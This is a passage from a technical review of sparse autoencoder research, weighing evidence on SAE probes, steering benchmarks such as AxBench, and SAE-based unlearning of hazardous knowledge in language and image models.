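Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, under superposition, a linear probe can itself fail when concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose concept A always appears with concept B in training. A probe for A can then score well by detecting B, but such a probe will fail when A appears with C instead. Knowing which concepts are present would solve this. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they estimate that reading them out linearly takes about 20,000 dimensions, while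 a method that searches for a sparse explanation needs only about 920.

Classical sparse coding does such a search for each activation vector, minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, whereas an SAE's encoder uses a single pass. To find out whether the single pass is the cause, the researchers built artificial activations from known concepts and tested probes on new combinations of those concepts.

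With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy at every size tested, up to 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but fell behind the linear probe as the number of concepts grew. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Running sparse coding's slower search on the SAE's dictionary barely helped, so the SAE's main problem was that it had learned the wrong directions.

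They then tried real activations, using the eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench. These are average accuracies:

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. The SAE beat raw activations on only one, by 0.07 points, well within the noise. Sparse coding's gain over raw activations is also only 0.17 points on both models, and the method requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. These datasets don't test new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts a larger advantage. The study gives some reason to think that a better dictionary could improve probes, but no SAE yet provides such a dictionary.

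### Does a task with labels favour ordinary probes?

An ordinary probe is trained on labels, but an SAE learns its features without them, so an SAE feature may track something slightly different from what the labels mean. One reader of the DeepMind post suggested that a model might have its own version of "harmful intent" that only partly overlaps with the benchmark's. A feature for the model's version would be worse at detecting the benchmark's version but could still be more useful for understanding the model.

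This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't exist in the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, where the labels are the true features. The probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on this data still detected those features clearly better than the best SAE did. However, the probes had about 1.6 million labelled activations, so the comparison hardly tests what happens when labels are scarce.

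When only one class is scarce, there are simpler remedies than an SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. On spam, doubling the positive examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positive examples, nearly all of them artificial, while linear probes levelled off. That may be a real advantage for SAE probes, but the evidence comes from one fairly easy task.

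Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected to the DeepMind test on different grounds. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point about their own study. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote that study, replied to Marks that he would have accepted a slightly worse SAE probe, but that a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts for a task people care about.

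Both points have merit. The results are strong evidence against using SAE probes as general-purpose detectors, but only weak evidence against the idea that SAEs find meaningful structure.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the shifted datasets, with language models in place of people. One model described the eight features that best separated the classes, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another, but didn't help on the third. These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost in the shift. In the "living room" task, the feature ranked last, supposedly for laboratory equipment, even had a slightly higher AUC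 on the French texts than the one ranked first (0.648 versus 0.640).

Marks sees more promise in SAE features when no labelled data can separate the property of interest from something else, as when every nurse in a dataset is a woman. Another commenter doubts that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### Is a readable probe worth some accuracy?

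A less accurate probe could still be preferable if people can see what it relies on. Goodfire gives this as a reason to use SAE probes, since someone can check whether the features make sense. It describes the features in the Rakuten probe as very interpretable but reports no results on their interpretability.

Accurate SAE probes tend to use more features than a person can take in. Accuracy rose with the number of features on almost all of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. Tillman and Mossing used about 1,000 features, and Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1,024. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, most people preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts. With plenty of training data, however, Tillman and Mossing's harassment probe did nearly as well with only ten features, which a person could realistically check.

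Short lists can mislead too, because the descriptions may be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that description would have discarded a feature that worked very well. The feature that revealed a flaw in the ChatGPT dataset responded to full stops, but its description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". The researchers found the flaw by looking at the texts on which the feature was active, and anyone can do the same with an ordinary probe.

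## Do SAE features steer language models well?

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, while a probe only reads them. Each SAE feature has a direction in the decoder, so someone who wants a model to talk about bridges can look for a bridge feature and add its direction to the activations. A feature that is a mediocre detector might still steer well, because steering depends on how the direction affects later layers, not on when the feature is active.

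### Turning a feature up

The simplest method is to add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction d to the activation vector x at one layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here α is the strength. Researchers usually do this on every token, and the later layers then work from x′ instead of x.

They can also clamp the feature, which means replacing its activation c with a fixed value α. An SAE never reconstructs x perfectly, so careful implementations add the missing part back afterwards. The result is

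x′ = x + (α − c)d

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of the feature's direction, but the amount depends on how active the feature already was. The toy crop (2, 5, 3) contained two units of the wheel direction (1, 2, 0). Adding three units gives (5, 11, 3), while clamping the wheel feature to 3 adds only one unit and gives (3, 7, 3).

In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet started describing itself as the bridge. This shows that a feature can have a strong and recognisable effect, but one striking example is weak evidence about the average feature.

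The strength is hard to get right. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example with a feature for hair in a Gemma 2 model, which had to continue the words "She saw a":

| Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black; no mention of hair |
| Best | A girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess" |
| High | The word "hair" over and over |

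The best strength also differs between features. In other examples from the same paper, it was 1.6 for a feature about crime and 6 for one about activism, measured in multiples of the strongest feature activation on the prompt. Anyone steering with a new feature has to generate text at several strengths and compare the results.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with other methods on a large scale. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers from each model. For each layer, they did the following:

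1. Take 500 concepts from the descriptions that a language model had written for the SAE's features, such as "terms related to apple trees".
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that contain the concept and collect 72 that don't. The supervised methods learn from these.
3. For the prompting baseline, have GPT-4o-mini write a prompt telling the model to work the concept into its answers.
4. Steer the model with each method while it answers ten everyday instructions. Use five answers to choose the strength for that concept and the other five for the score.

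The methods differ in how much they train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, and LoRA trains small matrices that are added to them. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detecting and steering. Difference in means requires no optimisation. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction.

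A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges each answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the last rating drops to 0, the term 1/F becomes infinite and the score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33. The score is designed this way because steering has failed if the model only repeats "hair" or ignores the concept.

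In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) amplified a feature for China and asked Gemma for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

AxBench also has a detection task, in which each method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some negative examples are deliberately misleading, such as those that use a related word in a different sense. The table gives the average detection AUC across all four layers and the average steering score for each model, out of 2.

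| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
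| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

SAE steering did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and worse than difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods. Because the scoring uses a harmonic mean, a score of 0.17 could mean that one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. It probably doesn't mean that most answers were slightly good. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the features instead of adding their directions, which did even worse.

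Prompting improved a lot from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, while SAE steering barely changed. LoReFT was as good as prompting on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting was well ahead of every other method. This makes sense, since prompting relies on the model following instructions, which larger models do better.

The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept evidently doesn't always make the model write about it.

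### Was the benchmark fair to SAEs?

Poor feature descriptions may have lowered the SAEs' scores, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The probing experiments showed that these descriptions can be badly wrong. If AxBench takes a wrong description as its concept, it scores the SAE on producing something its feature never represented. The supervised methods don't have this problem because they learn from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the description.

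Their own results suggest that labels are only part of the explanation. In the second SAE condition, they ignored the descriptions and chose whichever feature best separated the labelled texts. Detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, so the descriptions had often pointed to the wrong feature, but steering did not improve.

AxBench takes its concepts from the SAE's own list, which also helps SAEs in one respect, because every concept comes with a feature that at least has the right label. Someone who wants to steer a model starts with a concept, though, and the dictionary may have no feature for it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) list this and the work of finding the right feature as disadvantages of SAE steering.

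The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had another handicap because they were trained on the base model, while AxBench steers the chat model. But the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B were trained on the chat model and scored about the same, so this mismatch can't explain much.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the training texts and steering prompts, so it may have favoured methods whose output resembles its own writing. It also makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature for physical training and asked for a house in ASCII art, the model drew the house using the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), but the judge gave 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

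Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish students rate steered texts. The students gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured particular methods, though the trial was too small to rule this out. But GPT-4o-mini would have to be wrong about most of the SAE answers to account for the whole gap between 0.17 and 1.07.

### Features that respond and features that produce

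Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench mostly used the wrong features. A description usually reflects what a feature responds to, but steering needs a feature that makes the model produce the concept. They call these input features and output features, and developed a score for each.

Both scores use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the output of the model's last layer into token predictions. This gives the tokens that the direction would promote if the layers in between left it unchanged. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in this list.

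To calculate the output score, they turn the feature up strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction for the next word and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is that token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. Suppose turning up the hair feature makes " hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so 1 − r/V is almost exactly 1 and P is about 0.8. Any token with a substantial probability will rank near the top, so the score is in practice close to the token's probability.

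The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. Features in the first half of a model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

One input feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at medium strength had no visible effect. At high strength, the model produced "school school school", as if continuing a phrase that began with "primary". Even features with high input and output scores sometimes behaved like this. For example, turning up a feature for "contact" produced a text full of "lenses".

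Features with high output scores steered better. Arad and colleagues counted how often each feature's top 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. This test is a little circular, since the output score already measures whether turning up the feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test because it measures whether the described concept appears in the steered text.

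| Features used, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but they are comparing their best results with the original AxBench scores. Their new run scored higher than the original even before they removed any features. Compared with that higher baseline, selecting features improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

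Some of the rest probably comes from the scoring. They used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they averaged each rating over the five answers before taking the harmonic mean. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, then averages the results. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the opposite. In AxBench both score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score and often raises it, but the scores for LoRA and prompting come from the original method.

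Selection also removes concepts. If every feature for a concept has a low output score, the concept drops out of the SAE's average, while the other methods are still scored on all 500. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts were left. If half had dropped out at layer 20, counting them as failures would lower the SAE's score from 0.546 to 0.273, slightly below its score without selection. The output score takes little compute and helps find features worth steering with, but the comparison with LoRA doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as LoRA can.

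### Starting from better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen attacked the label problem directly. Instead of asking a language model what a feature means, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball":

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, predict that the post has a certain tag.
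2. Score how well these predictions match the real tags, with an adjustment for how common each tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped each selected feature in Gemma-2-9B, choosing the strength separately for each one, and scored the answers with AxBench's method. On several forums, the SAE features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it had also improved, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than a long automatic description.

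SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from the other two ratings. The features got the concept into the text but made it less fluent or less relevant to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in products for that reason.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results complicate the account of Arad and colleagues. When they left out the output score and selected features only by when they were active, steering got only slightly worse. Yet AxBench also selected features by their activity on labelled texts, without any benefit. A likely reason for the difference is that AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore the other tags.

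One of their checks supports this. They took the features their method had selected, gave them back their old automatic descriptions, and found that they still steered better than random features. So the gain came partly from choosing features that are easy to steer with and not only from labelling them correctly. (Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench used one strength for all features, but it chose a strength for each concept, so this can't account for the difference.)

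The study shows that some SAE features steer well, but not how many, and the result may not extend to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs and couldn't steer the model well.

### Newer methods and the gap to prompting

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This raised AxBench scores on all three models tested, most on Gemma-2-2B and least on Gemma-2-9B. Like the output score, this criterion measures a feature's effect on the model's output, and the two results together are good reason to select features by that effect.

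Steering can also use several features at once, but choosing which to combine is difficult. Most methods score each feature and take the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) drew random subsets from the highest-scoring candidates and found that some steered better than the top few. A feature's score evidently doesn't measure how well it works with others. Finding a better subset by trial and error would require generating many more texts, which makes SAE steering less convenient.

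Supervised steering has improved over the same period. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called RePS. It uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first response more likely when the intervention promotes the concept, and the second more likely when it suppresses the concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat earlier ways of training the same interventions and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, though prompting still worked better.

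Bao and colleagues reduced the damage that steering does to the text by applying their vector to only a few prompt tokens, and to none of the tokens the model generates. Their vector did better on AxBench than vectors that act on every token. They also train the vector's strength together with its direction, which removes the need to search for a good strength afterwards.

Unlike SAE features, these methods need training examples for each concept, but RePS uses only 72 pairs of responses per concept, and a language model can write them from a short description. The best SAE results also relied on labelled posts to find the features. The SAE therefore saves less work than it seems to, and someone who can describe the concept in words can put it in a prompt instead.

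As of late 2026, SAE steering had not outperformed prompting on AxBench in any of these comparisons. Careful selection has brought some features close to LoRA, but LoRA itself scored far below prompting on the larger model. AxBench favours prompting in one way, because all its concepts are easy to put into words and Gemma's developers trained the chat models to follow instructions. Steering might do better where prompts are unreliable. When Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to keep a model from mentioning a concept, the model withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a restriction, while instructions in the prompt often failed. It remains to be seen whether SAE features share this advantage of trained interventions.

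Steering can also help check a feature's description. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that supports the label in a way that a list of activating texts can't. Jørgensen and Hansen see this as a better use for SAE steering than controlling a product. However, failing the check doesn't show that a label is wrong. The "primary" feature was active on exactly the word "primary", yet turning it up produced only "school".

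## Can SAE features remove knowledge or bias from a model?

Steering usually turns a feature up, but the same arithmetic can turn one down. SAE unlearning does this to try to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. For example, if a few features carry most of a model's knowledge about dangerous viruses, turning them down might make the model fail only at that subject. Retraining the model without the unwanted texts would be more thorough, but it is far too expensive for a large model. Turning features down could also remove a bias from a classifier, if some of them carry the property that the classifier should ignore.

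### Pushing a feature below zero

The usual procedure, which SAEBench's unlearning score also follows, needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to be removed, and the retain set, often Wikipedia articles, represents everything else.

1. Measure how often each feature is active on the two sets.
2. Discard features that are active on more than about 1% of the tokens in the retain set.
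3. From the rest, keep the 10 or 20 features that are active most often on the forget set.
4. While the model runs, clamp each of these features to zero or to a negative value whenever it activates.

Clamping a feature to zero seems the natural choice, because it only removes the feature. If a feature with direction d has an activation of 5, clamping it to zero subtracts 5d from the model's activations, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 25d. The extra 20d isn't needed to remove the feature, and it pushes the activations in the opposite direction, possibly to values they never normally take.

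Researchers then measure how much accuracy the model has lost on questions about the target subject and how much it has kept on other questions. With four possible answers, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so the goal is to score 25% on the target subject. A score well below that would mean that the model still retains information that steers it away from the correct answer.

### The first test

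Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used SAE features to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma chat models. They started with 1,273 questions on the subject from the WMDP benchmark. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

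The first test used a single feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. On one question that activated it, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 when the feature was clamped to zero. Its answer became less certain between −10 and −15, and by −20 it gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't drop until the clamp went below −30. With the feature clamped, the model failed the question in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, about as often as if it were guessing, but for other questions and features this number ranged from 2 to 24.

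Clamping worked less well for removing a whole subject, which takes more features. Farrell and colleagues compared it with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an established method that changes the model's weights. RMU trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to a random vector, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Both methods could lower Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the hazardous questions by similar amounts, but clamping lowered accuracy more on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. Clamping harmed the prediction of general web text less, probably because most web text never activates the chosen features. Farrell and colleagues judged clamping's side effects to be as large as RMU's or larger, and concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve.

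RMU doesn't remove knowledge cleanly either. It raised the share of questions that the smaller Gemma model answered "A" from 25% to 62%. People can also sometimes recover knowledge that an unlearning method has suppressed, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Intervening only on relevant texts

Farrell and colleagues' method clamps a feature wherever it activates, so a single mention of a mutation in a history essay is enough to disturb the model. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a gate that looks at the whole text first. For a text x of T tokens, they calculate

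ρ(x) = (number of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / T

and intervene only if ρ(x) is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 95% of the Wikipedia texts in the retain set fall below it. Suppose it is 0.2. A 100-token essay with two tokens that activate a chosen feature has a ρ of 0.02, and the model processes it normally. A question with a ρ of 0.4 triggers the gate, which clamps all the chosen features on every token, including tokens where they were inactive.

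They also chose the features differently, by comparing each feature's average squared activation on the two sets. They justify this with a proof that, under some simplifying assumptions, the squared activation is proportional to the effect of setting a feature to zero. But their method sets features to −c, where c can be as large as 500. By their formula, the effect then depends on (f + c)², where f is the activation, and with such a large c it hardly depends on f. The squared activation is still a sensible sign that a feature belongs to the subject, but the proof is little help in predicting the clamp's effect.

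The test used Gemma-2-2B and the 522 hazardous biology questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. Each method's result comes from the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on other questions.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
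| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Gated clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Gated clamping lowered the model's accuracy on the targeted material to near chance, with almost no loss elsewhere. Four methods that change the model's weights removed almost nothing under the 99% rule.

The gate seems to account for most of the reduction in side effects. When Muhamed and colleagues switched it off but kept their features, strong clamping still removed the knowledge, but accuracy on other subjects fell. Their way of choosing features also helped remove the knowledge. With the gate off, it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 8% on average compared with the older selection method at the same clamping strength.

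The "other subjects" were again history, geography, computer science and ageing. When the target was hacking instead of biology, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology. When the target was biology, the test therefore didn't measure whether the model could still do ordinary biology, and a gate that ruined its answers on the whole subject, including photosynthesis, could pass.

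A second experiment is more reassuring. The researchers trained a model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget them while remembering a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score for the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. It could still recite some passages, as its score for word-for-word recall fell only from 15.8 to 8.7. RMU barely reduced the score for knowledge of the books, to 32.6. It had halved the score for hazardous biology, so it may not have been well tuned for this task.

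Gated clamping amounts to detecting a subject and then disrupting the model. The main comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to detect the subject with an ordinary probe and then block the answer. Ordinary probes did at least as well as SAE probes in most of the detection studies, so there is no strong reason to expect this alternative to do worse.

### Changing the weights

Clamping leaves the weights as they were, so it works only as long as somebody runs the SAE alongside the model. That is no help to a developer who wants to publish the weights. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use the SAE only during training. They pick features that are much more active on the target text than on related harmless text, then train small LoRA matrices to do three things at once:

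- lower the activations of the chosen features on the target text;
- keep the model's activations on harmless text close to the original ones;
- keep its last layer close to the original on 20 harmless sentences about the subject, so that it can still write fluently.

The harmless text for the biology task is general biology, and the retention test uses school and college biology questions. The studies of clamping did not include this check. Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, another method that changes the weights. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best on half of the questions and reported results on the other half. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

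| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
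| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

On Llama, CRISP lowered the score for ordinary biology by less than 3 points, while RMU lowered it by 9. On Gemma, CRISP removed slightly less of the targeted knowledge than RMU but kept nearly all the ordinary biology. The differences were smaller for hacking. The scores for ordinary computer science are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions, so a gap of one or two points would be only one or two answers.

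This is the best result for SAE unlearning in language models, because the design is careful and the retention test is hard. It is less clear that the result is due to the SAE, because RMU also differs from CRISP in training different layers and having no term for fluency. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 20 training sentences and the prompts for the fluency test, and also produced the ratings, which may have favoured CRISP on fluency. The comparison doesn't include a version of CRISP that suppresses neurons, or directions found by difference in means, which would have shown what the features add.

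*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a control, because its method is RMU with two additions. RMU pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector. Wang and colleagues choose that vector from the space spanned by the features least active on the forget set, and they penalise weight changes outside the space spanned by the most active ones. They used the same learning rate, number of batches and loss weights for both methods, so any difference in results should come from the additions.

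On the WMDP questions about hacking, accuracy fell from 37.6% to 27.1% with RMU and to 23.9% with the new method. Guessing gives 25%, so RMU had already removed most of the accuracy above that level. Wang and colleagues present the 3.2-point gap between the methods as better forgetting, though with about 2,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two. The new method preserved other abilities somewhat better, scoring 42.1% against RMU's 39.8% on school mathematics and 48.5% against 47.1% on a test of truthfulness, though it was half a point worse on general knowledge.

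It also beat an SAE baseline by a huge margin, but that baseline was very weak. The baseline subtracted one feature's direction from the activations, whereas Farrell and colleagues had used 10 or more features and clamped them only when active. With this subtraction, the model got every mathematics question wrong. The main comparison also lacks a version with two random spaces of the same size. This matters because many of the SAE's 16,000 features are probably never active on text about hacking, and the choice among those is close to arbitrary.

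### Larger dictionaries

If one feature covers both hazardous and harmless biology, no way of clamping it will separate them. A larger dictionary might split it. Hatua and colleagues tested this on models that they had first trained on profiles of made-up authors, so that they knew exactly where the knowledge came from. They then tried to make each model forget one author at a time and measured

selectivity = (rise in loss on the forgotten author) / (rise in loss on the others)

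A score of 1 means the intervention did equal damage to both. For GPT-2 Large, selectivity was 1.08 with about 4,000 features and 5.52 with 64,000. For Llama 3.2 1B it rose from 3.08 to 6.06, but for GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the features active on the forgotten author and those active on the others fell by about half, which fits the idea that the features had split. The Llama results fit this idea less well, because selectivity improved between 4,000 and 16,000 features even though overlap rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.95.

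Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much the model forgot. A rise of 0.06 against 0.01 scores the same as a rise of 6 against 1. The intervention was also mild, because it only shrank activations towards zero, which had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' example. Hatua and colleagues didn't test any rival unlearning method, so their result can help someone choose a dictionary but not decide whether to use an SAE.

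### Removing objects from generated images

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Its activations form a grid, with one vector for each patch of the image, and an SAE can decompose each vector as it does a token's. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) finds the features that respond to an unwanted object or style and multiplies them by a negative number while the model generates the image. This slows the model by about 10%. The paper reports the best results to date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles.

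An ordinary SAE may spread one object over several features, so *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains its SAE with labels to give each object its own feature. Much like CRISP, *PEAK* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to guide changes to the diffusion model's weights.

UnlearnCanvas counts an object as removed if a classifier no longer recognises it, so a ruined picture can also pass. In June 2026, several of SAEmnesia's developers published a critical study of SAE unlearning methods, including their own. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that at typical strengths, about 28% of SAeUron's altered activation values lay outside the range the model normally produces. An image-and-text model detected visible flaws in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2% of those from the unaltered diffusion model.

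Their remedy uses the SAE only to find the object. Wherever an SAE feature for the object is more active than its average, they replace that patch and its neighbors with random patches from the rest of the image. They don't multiply anything, so they don't have to search for the right strength. In the table, G-SAE is another SAE trained with labels, and SalUn changes the model's weights without using an SAE.

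| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Flawed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 93.5% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
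| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 22.5% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% | – |

Replacing patches cut the share of flawed pictures by 48% to 71% and improved every average. On a sample of 150 images, a majority of the 18 annotators saw flaws in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures and 10% of those with replaced patches. In a separate comparison, people who had a preference chose the version with replaced patches 885 times out of 927. With an SAE for another model, SDXL Turbo, replacing patches cut the share of flawed pictures from 61% to 8%, but both methods removed the object only 14% of the time.

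On this benchmark, SalUn, a simpler baseline without an SAE, beat all but one of the SAE methods. G-SAE with replaced patches scored one point higher than SalUn, but its SAE had learned from labels that named the objects in advance. SAeUron's SAE, the only one of the three that learned its concepts without labels, was 10 points behind SalUn even with replaced patches. The main comparison doesn't include a method that chooses which patches to replace without an SAE, though any tool that can locate a horse in a picture could do this.

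### Deleting a bias by reading the features

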